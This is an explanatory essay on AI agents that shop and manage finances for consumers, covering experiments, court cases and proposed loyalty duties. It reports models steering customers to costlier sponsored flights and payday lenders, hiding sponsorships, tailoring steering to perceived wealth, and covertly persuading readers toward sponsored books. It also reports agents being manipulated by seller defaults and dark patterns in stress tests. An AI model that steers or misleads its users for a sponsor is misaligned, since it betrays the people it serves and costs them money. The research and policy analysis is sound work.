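
Qiu and Mei knew of no working service that openly auctioned places inside the text of the AI's answers, although researchers have designed such auctions. The companies' descriptions are promises, and outsiders can check where an advert appears much more easily than how it influences the answer above it.

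Adverts also work only if somebody sees them, and nobody is reading the screen when an agent renews a policy overnight. The advertising that pays for free chatbots therefore can't pay for agents that act alone. Their providers will have to charge users, take a share of each sale, or sell their own products. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity have all built ways to buy things inside their assistants. A commission on those purchases would create a stronger conflict of interest than a labelled advert does, because it would pay the provider for the agent's choice.

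### Sponsored flights and payday loans

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what 23 language models do when their operator has a commercial interest in the answer. Each model played a booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. Its instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour those airlines' flights. A customer then asked for help choosing between two flights, one of which was sponsored and cost about twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random each time, so a preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

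Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference.

The models also treated richer and poorer customers differently. Wu and colleagues hinted at each customer's circumstances through details such as occupation. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and only two for Claude 4.5 Opus. The well-off customers hadn't asked for a more expensive flight, and the models were guessing their income from hints, though one could defend such a gap because an extra $700 hurts a rich traveller less.

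In Inderst and Ottaviani's model of commissions, a larger commission distorts advice more. Wu and colleagues tested this by telling language models that the commission was 1%, 10% or 20%, and that the customer had between $400 and $200,000. Most of the language models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission rate. The instruction to favour certain airlines seems to have mattered more than the size of the commission. A cap on commission rates might therefore do little to correct an agent that still had such an instruction. This evidence is limited, however, because many of the language models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have made them recommend it more.

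In a second test, which comes closer to delegation, the customer asked the assistant to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes interrupted the purchase to mention a sponsored flight. GPT-5.1 did this 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast every time. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, journey times or stopovers, but when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight in the first test, but it left out the sponsorship in about 98% of these cases.

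The loan test involved a more vulnerable customer, who was in serious financial trouble and asked an assistant for advice. The assistant's instructions were to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender, but every other model tested did so more than 60% of the time, despite the condition in their instructions.

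Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Most then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still recommended it some of the time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more often in nearly every version of this test, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A provider therefore can't assume that telling an agent to put the user first will work.

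Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten newer open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. When the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the flights, the average fell to 1%. This is encouraging for people who shop with a chatbot, but less useful to someone whose agent acts while they are on holiday, unless the agent's standing instructions request the comparison and someone reads the table.

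Maier and colleagues also found that such measurements are fragile. Their version initially put the rate for the flight test at under 5%, because a second AI model that graded the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict. They found two other hidden errors of similar size. The broad pattern held after they fixed the errors, but small differences between models in either study deserve little weight.

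### What the test instruction does and doesn't establish

The travel blog View from the Wing argues, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the flight test only shows models following instructions, and that a wealthy traveller might prefer a more expensive airline. The point about wealthy travellers is weak, because the researchers chose the sponsors at random. The point about instructions is partly right. Wu and colleagues wrote the commercial instruction themselves, so the test doesn't show what OpenAI, Google or any other provider does with its own products. But one mild sentence was enough to change what most of these models recommended, and users don't normally see the instructions that contain such sentences.

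In *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), Davood Wadi and Yu Ma varied which party a shopping agent was assigned to work for, as Li explains. Their subtitle gives the result as "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders". If the wording of a role can produce this bias, a provider could tilt its agent's choices by describing the agent as working for the store, without mentioning any sponsor.

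By contrast, *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) argues that ChatGPT tends to side with buyers, because it compares options and leaves people free not to buy. Tannenbaum searched the first replies to 279 requests for buying advice, taken from ordinary conversations with various GPT models between 2023 and 2025. About 23% of the replies contained a recommendation phrase such as "best option", 39% contained a qualification such as "it depends", and none contained a phrase such as "add to cart". Among 56 people who clearly wanted to buy something, 57% got a qualified answer and none got a push to complete the purchase. Newer answers from GPT-5.4 show a similar pattern. Phrases urging a transaction appeared in almost none of its answers to requests for recommendations or price comparisons, and in about 10% of its answers to prompts that already mentioned buying or booking.

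These are mostly keyword counts, and they don't measure whether the advice suited the buyer. Tannenbaum works for a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, and the paper argues for specialised sales agents. Still, the finding is compatible with the flight experiments. Models without a commercial instruction mostly give cautious advice, and many change their behaviour when they get one. In a very small trial of Tannenbaum's own, a model told to act as a sales representative proposed a next step in all five cases, while a general assistant did so in two. The sales model clearly chose the right product no more often than the general assistant.

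When an agent acts without asking, a lack of sales talk is also poor evidence that it serves the consumer, because it doesn't need to persuade anyone. It can move the couple's savings to a partner bank and send them a polite, balanced message about it.

### What shoppers notice

People could protect themselves from steering if they recognised it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) with 2,012 regular readers of e-books, who each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

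| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

In the accuracy figures, participants who noticed no bias count as zero. In the third condition, only 22% of participants reported noticing any promotion, even though the survey asked about it directly. The labels and the warning helped people identify sponsored books but did not significantly reduce how many chose one.

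The chatbots relied heavily on playing down the alternatives. They added caveats to books that were not sponsored or described them in only a sentence or two, and this predicted whether users chose a sponsored book better than praise did. The five models were about equally persuasive, whereas the models in the flight test differed widely, probably because Salvi and colleagues told their models to persuade and Wu and colleagues only encouraged theirs. Choosing a provider that uses a well-behaved model may protect users from mild commercial instructions, but much less from firm ones.

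Whether the steering hurt anyone is less clear. Participants could keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced real conviction, since people who had only given in to pressure should have been more likely to take the dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, compared with one point for the search page.

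This is a fair reason not to assume that every steered choice is bad, since two popular novels at similar prices may please a reader equally well. But the measure is coarse. The books cost $7.40 on average and most people still preferred the dollar, so it mainly shows who cared much about getting a book. It doesn't compare the chosen book with the one the reader would have picked without the chatbot. The researchers also planned the study to detect differences of around ten percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller decline. The loss from a worse savings account or insurance policy can be calculated in dollars, and the customer's satisfaction doesn't reduce it.

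### Why leaving may not discipline a provider

The risk that badly served users will leave, which providers can cite in their defence, limits steering but does not prevent it. Suppose steering costs a user *L* dollars a year, of which the user notices only a share *q*. Suppose also that the user would give up *k* dollars a year to avoid the effort and inconvenience of replacing the agent. Leaving appears worthwhile to the user only if *qL* is greater than *k*, so a provider can impose losses of up to *k* ÷ *q* dollars a year without driving the user away.

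If *k* is $60 and *q* is 0.25, the limit is $240 a year. A user who loses $200 notices only $50 of it, less than the $60 cost of replacing the agent, so they reasonably stay. The saver who missed out on $120 at the partner bank would notice only $30. Halving the cost of replacing an agent or doubling the share of losses that users notice would lower the limit to $120. But if the rival agent's steering also costs users $100 a year, switching recovers only the difference, and the limit rises to $340.

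These values are illustrative, and users don't all notice the same share of the loss. Suppose some users discover the whole loss and leave at once, while the others notice nothing. An honest provider earns $50 a year from each user, and steering would add $40. In the third book condition, 22% of people noticed promotion. If that share of users leaves, a provider that steers still earns $70 per original user in the first year (0.78 × 90). If 22% of the remaining users leave every year after that, the honest provider has earned more in total by the fifth year. If the remaining 78% never notice, steering stays more profitable indefinitely.

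A field experiment on search engines gives some idea of how people behave when leaving is easy. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, nearly all of whom preferred Google. They offered one group $10 to make Microsoft's Bing their default search engine for two days, and 81% of the Google users in that group accepted. After that, participants received no further instructions and could return to Google at any time. Of those who had switched, 60% were still using Bing after two weeks and 46% after two months.

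Among those who kept using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Those 42% made up roughly one in five of everyone who had switched. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the effort of switching was negligible and that 34% of users were persistently inattentive. The second version of the calculation, in which the same people never notice, therefore looks realistic for a large minority.

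The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the people they had paid to use it for two weeks, by reversing the order of its search results. These people rated Bing's quality lower, but Bing's share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. That is too little to distinguish from no effect, although the data are also consistent with a fall of up to nine points.

People might watch an agent more closely than a search engine if it was losing them hundreds of dollars. The typical Chrome user would have needed a payment of only $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, so staying with Bing did them little harm. But changing a search engine takes seconds, while replacing an agent means reconnecting a bank, a card and an email account, and teaching the new one what the old one had learned. Losses on insurance and savings are also harder to notice than bad search results.

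Attentive users can sometimes protect other users, as when Wealthfront halved its fund's fee for everyone after some customers complained. But an agent deals with each user separately, and the models in the flight test already varied their recommendations according to how rich the customer seemed. A provider could likewise build an agent that gave the best available deal to users who check its work and steered other users to the provider's partners, so the people most likely to complain would have no reason to.

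## How sellers' defaults affect agents, and how sellers respond to them

Even an honest provider doesn't control the websites where its agent shops. When the couple's agent opens their insurer's renewal page, the insurer may already have ticked a box for emergency cover and put the button for leaving three screens away. Sellers design such pages for people who click through without reading, but experiments mostly find that ticked boxes influence agents too, even though software can read a whole page in seconds.

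### Preselected groceries

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated online grocery shop. Each agent had to buy six items for a meal with friends, including bread, milk and coffee, and the shop offered two products of each kind. A third of the agents saw the two products side by side, with only their pictures and descriptions to tell them apart. For another third, the shop preselected one product. For the rest, it marked one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Within each pair, each product was the one preselected or marked for half of the agents, so agents that ignored the preselection or label would pick the favoured product about 50% of the time.

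The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and made 21,600 choices. Half the agents had step-by-step reasoning turned off, and half had it set to high. Agents kept the preselected product 86% of the time with reasoning and about 92% of the time without it.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Reasoning cut the figure for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash from 84% to 48%, so the preselection no longer affected its choices. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed less, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 100%. Defaults generally had more effect on the smaller models.

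Reasoning had the opposite effect on the satisfaction label. Agents chose the labelled product 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it, and for GPT-5.4 mini the figure rose from 91% to 99%. An agent that knows little else about the tomatoes has some reason to follow the label, because a true satisfaction rating, unlike a ticked box, is evidence of their quality. But the seller writes the label, so the rating may be false.

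Halimeh and colleagues adapted their shop from an earlier experiment with people, and the agents responded to both techniques more strongly than those people had. But the two products in each category were close substitutes, and the agent's instructions were to pick its "preferred product", with no mention of what the user liked. A user who doesn't care which milk arrives loses nothing when the agent keeps the shop's choice. So the experiment shows that a seller's default can determine an agent's choice when the agent has little other guidance, but not that an agent would keep an option that costs its user money. Mandates like the couple's "look after all this" also give an agent little guidance.

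Older models behaved similarly. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested eight of them, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini, on a game in which players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and spend points to look inside. Some rounds offered one basket as a default. The models were more susceptible to defaults and other nudges than people were, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor examples of human play removed the difference.

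In this game, however, susceptibility to the default raised scores. The default was the basket with the most points if all prizes were worth the same, so it was a sensible first guess. Offering it raised people's average score from about 161 points to 175, and GPT-4o mini's from 143 to 180, close to the 184 that perfect play would earn. Four models got exactly the same score as each other with the default, which suggests that they accepted it almost every time. As with automatic enrolment in pensions, the effect of accepting a default depends on how well it was chosen.

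### Shops that work against the user's request

*CAVEAT* deals with the problem of missing preferences by giving shopping agents requests that exactly one product fits. Each request sets requirements and asks for the best product on one or more measures, such as the cheapest laptop that meets them. Agents shopped in two versions of each of nine simulated marketplaces, one neutral and one that used eight common sales techniques to favour products other than the right one. All the information in both versions was true, and an agent could find it before paying. Across five model families, agents bought the right product 78.6% of the time in the neutral versions and 17.3% of the time in the others.

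The researchers also tried each technique alone on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning set to low. The model always bought the right product in the neutral version of this shop.

| Technique used | Bought the right product |
|---|---|
| Sponsored places near the top | 63% |
| Search ranking that favours some products | 75% |
| Part of the price revealed late | 83% |
| Preselected extras and bundles | 90% |
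| Discount badges and reference prices | 93% |
| Extra steps to reach or correct a choice | 95% |
| Badges and prominent reviews | 97% |
| Low-stock and popularity messages | 98% |
| All eight together | 52% |

Preselected extras misled this model only one time in ten, far less often than preselection determined the choice of groceries. The two experiments measure different things, but a clear request probably helps because it gives the agent a reason to reject the shop's selections.

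Agents failed mainly by ending their search too soon. In a larger catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning bought the right product 90% of the time in the neutral version but in none of 50 attempts in the other version, where it always settled for an acceptable product from the first page. Agents also assumed priorities that users hadn't stated. When a user asked for two qualities, such as low weight and long battery life, the agent usually bought whichever product was best on the quality mentioned first, among those it had looked at.

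Providers can fix some of these failures. In the ordinary catalogue, raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol from low to high increased its success rate from 52% to 90%. The researchers also built software that makes an agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gives it a tool to check, before buying, that its search is complete and the facts are settled. In the large catalogue, this software raised the success rate from zero to 80%. When the agent was only instructed to follow the same steps, without the software, the rate was just 13%. In one comparison, the software took 2.6 times as long to run as the basic agent, so a provider that charges a flat fee has a reason to leave it out.

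*CAVEAT* is a stress test, so its 17.3% figure is not an estimate of how often agents fail in real shops. The sales techniques always favoured the wrong products, and a near miss counted as a failure. But the test left out fake reviews and invented discounts, which some real sellers use. Sellers have begun to write marketing material for agents instead of people. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) found that such material can change how some leading models rank products.

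### A car-rental market with agents in it

The shops in these tests don't react to the agents, but a real seller that lost the income from a pre-ticked box would probably change its prices or its website. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, studied such reactions in a simulated car-rental market where language models played the renters, their agents and six rental companies.

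The companies charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80 to supply, and made up the difference with two extra charges. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves. The other was a pre-ticked add-on of up to $12, which renters could cancel online in two minutes, but only before a deadline that appeared deep in a twenty-clause agreement. An agent could therefore remove the add-on but not the refuelling charge.

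Renters without an agent read the terms on about 83% of days but cancelled the add-on in time in only 36% of rentals. An agent that was allowed to cancel once the renter had approved its plan raised this to 97%, though renters made about two-fifths of these cancellations themselves by following the plan. An agent that could only advise and send reminders raised it to 93%, but people are unlikely to follow advice so reliably. For example, most of the British households that Ofgem wrote to about cheaper energy did not switch.

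A company could defeat the agent by accepting cancellations only by phone. When it did, the share of add-ons that renters with an agent cancelled in time fell to 13%.

To find out how companies would respond over time, Huang and Xiao ran each market for eight periods without agents and then made several copies of it. In some copies, half of the 200 renters got an agent, and the companies either had to keep their old prices and terms or could change them. Every copy had the same renters and random events, so the researchers could separate the effect of the agents from the effect of the companies' response.

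On average across thirty markets, agents authorized to cancel saved their users $13.70 a day when companies couldn't respond and $8.70 when they could. The companies raised the daily rate by $4.40 and recovered roughly half of the fee income they had lost. They also lowered both extra charges, and dropped them altogether about a fifth of the time.

Only $5.00 of the remaining $8.70 saving came from cheaper bills, and the other $3.70 came from completing more bookings. Renters without an agent sometimes ran out of free time before they finished booking a car and had to spend $120 on taxis, which almost never happened to renters with an agent. Companies had little reason to take back the $3.70, since they also gain from completed bookings.

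### What happened to renters without an agent

Economic theory predicts that people without agents will subsidize those who have them, just as customers who stay with an insurer subsidize discounts for those who switch. Suppose a company makes an average profit of $10 per customer from an add-on, and agents then help half the customers avoid it. To break even, the company must raise its daily rate by $5 for everyone. Customers without an agent then pay both the higher rate and the add-on.

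Before running the full simulation, Huang and Xiao made a forecast with a simpler one, in which renters, agents and companies all followed fixed rules. The companies in the full simulation were much less aggressive than forecast.

| After companies had responded | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily saving for people with an agent | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Rise in the daily rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
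| Share of lost fee income recovered | 66% | 55% |
| Extra daily cost to people without an agent | $3.60 | $0.38 |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero, and could plausibly be anything from a saving of $0.60 to a cost of $1.30. People without agents paid the higher daily rate, but companies charged them for the add-on less often. When a company drops a hidden fee because too many customers avoid it, the customers who were still paying it benefit too.

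This favorable result is fragile. In the first ten markets, which were the original test, people without agents lost $1.71 a day, just large enough to distinguish from zero. In the next twenty, they saved a tiny amount. The outcome also depended on which language model ran the companies. When Huang and Xiao used a different family of models for every role, people without agents saved $4.70 a day, because these companies already charged low fees and mostly dropped them once agents arrived.

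The simulated renters were also very unlike real customers in that they opened the small print on most days, whereas tracking studies have found that between 0.1% and 1% of real shoppers open a software licence. The model failed a screening test that Huang and Xiao had set in advance to rule out such heavy readers, and they continued under a fallback plan. In a further version with renters who didn't read the small print, the companies kept higher fees and obstructed cancellation at half of the storefronts, and people without agents paid an estimated $5.60 a day more. That estimate is imprecise, but renters who don't read are closer to real customers, so the original warning from economic theory still deserves to be taken seriously.

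### Amazon against Perplexity and Muse

A seller can also protect its income from customers' inertia by blocking agents entirely. Large American banks already prevent outside agents from moving money on their own, and Amazon has gone to court to keep one agent off its site.

Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

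In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's site. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without permission after a formal warning, and had sent private user data to its own servers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that threatened its advertising and upselling.

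The order never took full effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended it and then overturned it on 4 August. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court held that the user accesses Amazon and the assistant is only a tool. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

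The ruling is limited in scope. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying that they had not established "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon has since relied on those terms. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's agent Muse, after Meta declined to stop Muse from shopping there. Muse users who try to shop on Amazon now see a message that an unauthorised agent violates conditions they have agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing the company of misleading the appeals court. The dispute has thus moved from hacking to contract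 law, and the appeals court did not decide how far a shop's terms can stop customers from sending an agent.

The ruling could leave users worse off than providers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now bring claims against users, since the court treated them as the ones who accessed the site. Someone who asked an agent to reorder washing powder would be unlikely to expect such a claim.

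### When sellers have good reasons to block agents

Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Both would be legitimate concerns. A shop that can't recognise an agent may struggle to tell it from a thief with a stolen password, and a provider that stores millions of people's login details is an attractive target for hackers. Meta said in its launch announcement, which Constantin quotes, that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and uses them from secure storage. That answers part of the concern about passwords, but it doesn't help Amazon recognise the agent.

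Sellers also can't be sure who pays for an agent's mistakes. The appeals court refused to rule on other kinds of liability, so a seller doesn't know whether it could hold the customer or the agent's provider responsible. Banks have a better case for caution than most shops, because a mistaken transfer is harder to undo than a mistaken order. If an agent orders the wrong sofa, the shop has to deal with the return, but if it sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, the bank may have to recover the money and then argue with the customer and the provider over the loss.

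These arguments support setting conditions for agents as much as banning them. A seller could require agents to identify themselves, use a limited login and have a provider that accepts responsibility for errors. However, identification also helps sellers who want to treat agents differently. The rental companies in Huang and Xiao's simulation could not see which customers had an agent, so they had to lower a charge for everyone or for nobody. A company that recognised agents could drop the add-on for their users and keep it for everyone else.

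Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable for new purchases, since a shop that turns away agents loses some sales and customers can go elsewhere. It is much weaker for cancellations, because a streaming service that refuses an agent's request to cancel keeps the customer's money, and the customer can't cancel through another company.

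Amazon's motives are mixed as well. It complained that agents bypass its personalised pages and so show people products without regard to their shopping history. But those pages also help Amazon sell advertising, and its Alexa for Shopping competes with the agents it wants to exclude. Goldman argues more generally that website operators need the power to stop hostile attacks but will claim more of it than they need.

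### Laws that would give agents access

Van Loo argues in *Consumer Agents* that businesses have blocked helpful tools for years and that the law too often lets them. One of his examples is Block Party, an app that let people harassed on Twitter block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive message. The app closed after Twitter ended its free access.

Van Loo traces the problem to the 1930s. American laws from that decade gave workers help from trade unions and placed special duties on investment advisers, but consumer law dealt only with the buyer and the seller. Regulators have since tried to ban one harmful sales practice after another. He thinks they can't keep up, because businesses have countless ways to make people pay more, and a government that tried to police all of them would have to control much of the economy. An agent that compares prices with all fees included could protect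 its user from many of these practices at once.

Van Loo therefore proposes that lawmakers first remove the obstacles that agents face, if necessary by requiring large businesses to share data with the agents. California's 2018 privacy law, for example, requires businesses to let consumers obtain their data in a machine-readable form, which they can pass on to someone else. Van Loo expects such laws to appeal even to opponents of regulation because the laws rely mainly on markets, though he acknowledges that evidence of their success is limited so far.

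A right to data would let the couple's agent read their policy and find a better one, but the agent still couldn't cancel the old policy if the insurer accepted cancellations only by phone. Huang and Xiao conclude that regulators should give particular attention to the cancellation step, and their results suggest that a right to cancel through an agent could be worth more than a right to data. New York City's rule on cancelling subscriptions already makes it hard for sellers to justify phone-only cancellation for customers who signed up online.

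Access laws would also help disloyal agents. A bank required to admit any agent its customers chose would have to admit one whose provider earns commission from a rival bank. Van Loo therefore combines access with a higher standard for some consumer agents than for ordinary sellers, such as a fiduciary duty.

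## A legal duty of loyalty for agents and their providers

Van Loo suggests holding consumer agents to a fiduciary duty, as the law already does with lawyers, trustees and investment advisers. A *duty of loyalty* is a legal duty to act in another person's interest and not to profit from undisclosed conflicts. Most providers of consumer agents probably don't owe their users this duty, even though a person doing the same work would.

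### What the law requires of a human agent

Suppose the couple had paid a neighbour to look after their insurance, subscriptions and savings. Under the law of agency, the neighbour would have to stay within their instructions, take reasonable care and tell them about anything relevant to the job, such as a payment from an insurer. The neighbour would also have to put the couple's interests first in everything the job covered.

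A duty of loyalty is stricter than a rule against causing harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades shares using information acquired while representing a client, which breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing. Similarly, a neighbour who secretly accepted $40 from a bank couldn't excuse it by showing that the couple now earned more interest than before. The secret payment would be a breach whichever account theirs was compared with.

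An AI agent can't owe this duty itself, because the law treats software as a tool of the person using it. The federal appeals court took a similar view of Perplexity's shopping assistant, although it was interpreting a hacking law. An agent also has no money to pay compensation.

The company behind the agent is a legal person, but an agency relationship also requires the principal to control directly what the agent does. The couple can tell Meta's Muse to cancel a subscription, but they can't tell Meta how Muse should compare insurers. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore think judge-made law is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on providers. This is awkward, because users who have little control over an agent are the ones who most need its provider to be loyal.

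They conclude that lawmakers or regulators would have to create the duty, using agency law as a template. Some providers already owe one because of their business. SoFi Wealth, for example, owed its clients loyalty as an investment adviser. The gap in legal coverage is wider for agents that handle shopping, subscriptions and household bills.

### The Stanford proposal

In their August 2026 brief for Stanford University, Genasci Smith and colleagues propose putting the duty on both the developer that trained the underlying model and the deployer that runs the agent. This matters for a product like Robinhood's trading agent, which runs on another company's model, because either company could build in a preference that the other doesn't know about.

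The duty would include at least four obligations:

1. *Disclosure.* Companies must reveal referral fees, shared revenue and other commercial ties that could influence the agent's decisions.
2. *No harmful self-preference.* They must not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. *Limits on data.* They may use what the agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
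4. *Consent for high-stakes acts.* The agent must get the user's clear agreement before certain serious actions, for example in financial services.

Disclosure is the weakest of the four for people who delegate. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it helps only if the user has the time and skill to judge the conflict and has an alternative. A user may also never see the options that the agent rejected. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels and a warning didn't significantly reduce sponsored choices, even though those readers were looking at a screen when they decided.

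The limits on data protect users even when the provider doesn't change what the agent recommends. An agent with access to a couple's email can detect whether they open renewal notices. The provider could sell that information to an insurer, which would pay for it because it shows which customers are unlikely to notice a higher renewal price.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the duty only when an agent acts with delegated authority, and only within that authority. They model this on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the main American law on workplace pensions, which makes a company a fiduciary "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. They would begin with industries such as health care and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist.

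The narrow scope makes the proposal easier to pass and enforce, but it doesn't cover all steering. If an assistant shows the couple three banks that all pay commission and they pick one, the provider can argue that they made the decision themselves. A provider could also try to avoid the duty by biasing the search and then asking for a quick approval at the end. Starting with finance and health would also leave the couple's streaming subscription uncovered at first.

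### The AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has made the most detailed attempt to write such duties into American law. In a summary, his office promises that agents will "act with a duty of loyalty to their user" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The draft bill of June 2026 imposes a list of specific duties but doesn't use the phrase "duty of loyalty".

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) combines these duties with a right of access. Anyone using an online platform with more than 50 million American customers could appoint an agent, and the platform would have to let it act on the same terms as the user. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, sees independent agents as a possible counterweight to the power of platforms. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026), she also warns that agents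 could let platforms control what people do as well as what they see.

In return for access, the provider would have to register with the FTC, and its agents would have to meet certain standards. The draft calls an authorised AI agent a "custodial user agent". Such an agent could not manage a user's purchases or accounts in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep records that the user could see, and never sell the user's data or use it for advertising.

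Users could not waive these protections by contract, terms of service or any other form of consent. A clause like Schwab's, which treats enrolment as consent, would therefore not excuse a breach.

A provider's lawyers could exploit some of the draft's wording. The ban on self-interest covers benefits to the "custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software, but commission goes to the provider. A court might well read the clause as covering the provider too, since software can't benefit from anything. But the draft also leaves "detriment" undefined, so the provider whose agent chose the partner bank could argue that the saver suffered no detriment compared with doing nothing.

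The bill's definition of an agent is also a problem because it covers only software that a user has authorised to deal with a large platform in a documented, "scope-limited" and revocable way. The couple's instruction to "look after all this" has no clear scope, so their agent might fall outside the definition and owe them no duty under the bill. If their insurer has fewer than 50 million customers, it wouldn't have to give the agent access either.

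The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the bill is designed for agents that use a separate entry point to a platform, and does not address an agent that takes over the user's browser and acts as the user. Perplexity's assistant works this way. The bill also doesn't settle when an agent's purchase legally binds its user, or who pays if the agent exceeds its authority. The firm gives the example of a request for "a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected.

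Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee the same day, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Genasci Smith and colleagues were therefore out of date when they called it a discussion draft in August. The bill is not law, and the committee may change it considerably.

### Rules that already apply

Britain has no specific law on consumer agents, and its regulators are relying on general laws. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It says an agent that steers or misleads people in ways that harm their economic interests is "likely to be unlawful". The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, according to Ashurst's *Free agent?*.

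The CMA's guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), came out on the same day but focuses on companies that use agents to deal with their own customers. Its examples include answering customers' questions, processing refunds and recommending products. These customers know that the agent acts for the company. The question of loyalty arises much more directly when a consumer asks an agent to deal with other companies.

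On 30 October, the four regulators that make up the DRCF set out how existing law applies to these personal agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). Two weeks later they wrote to ministers about what they expect from companies. Some firms had talked to the regulators early, but "engagement has not been consistently early or open", according to a passage quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026). When Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) responded that the company must treat people fairly, protect their interests appropriately and act in good faith.

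Duties of good faith and fairness are close to a duty of loyalty but probably require less. Suppose a provider states clearly at sign-up that its agent considers only ten partner banks. It has misled nobody, and a saver whom the agent moves from 1.0% to 3.6% may have no complaint under consumer law. But a neighbour who had agreed to find the couple the best account would have to look beyond those ten banks.

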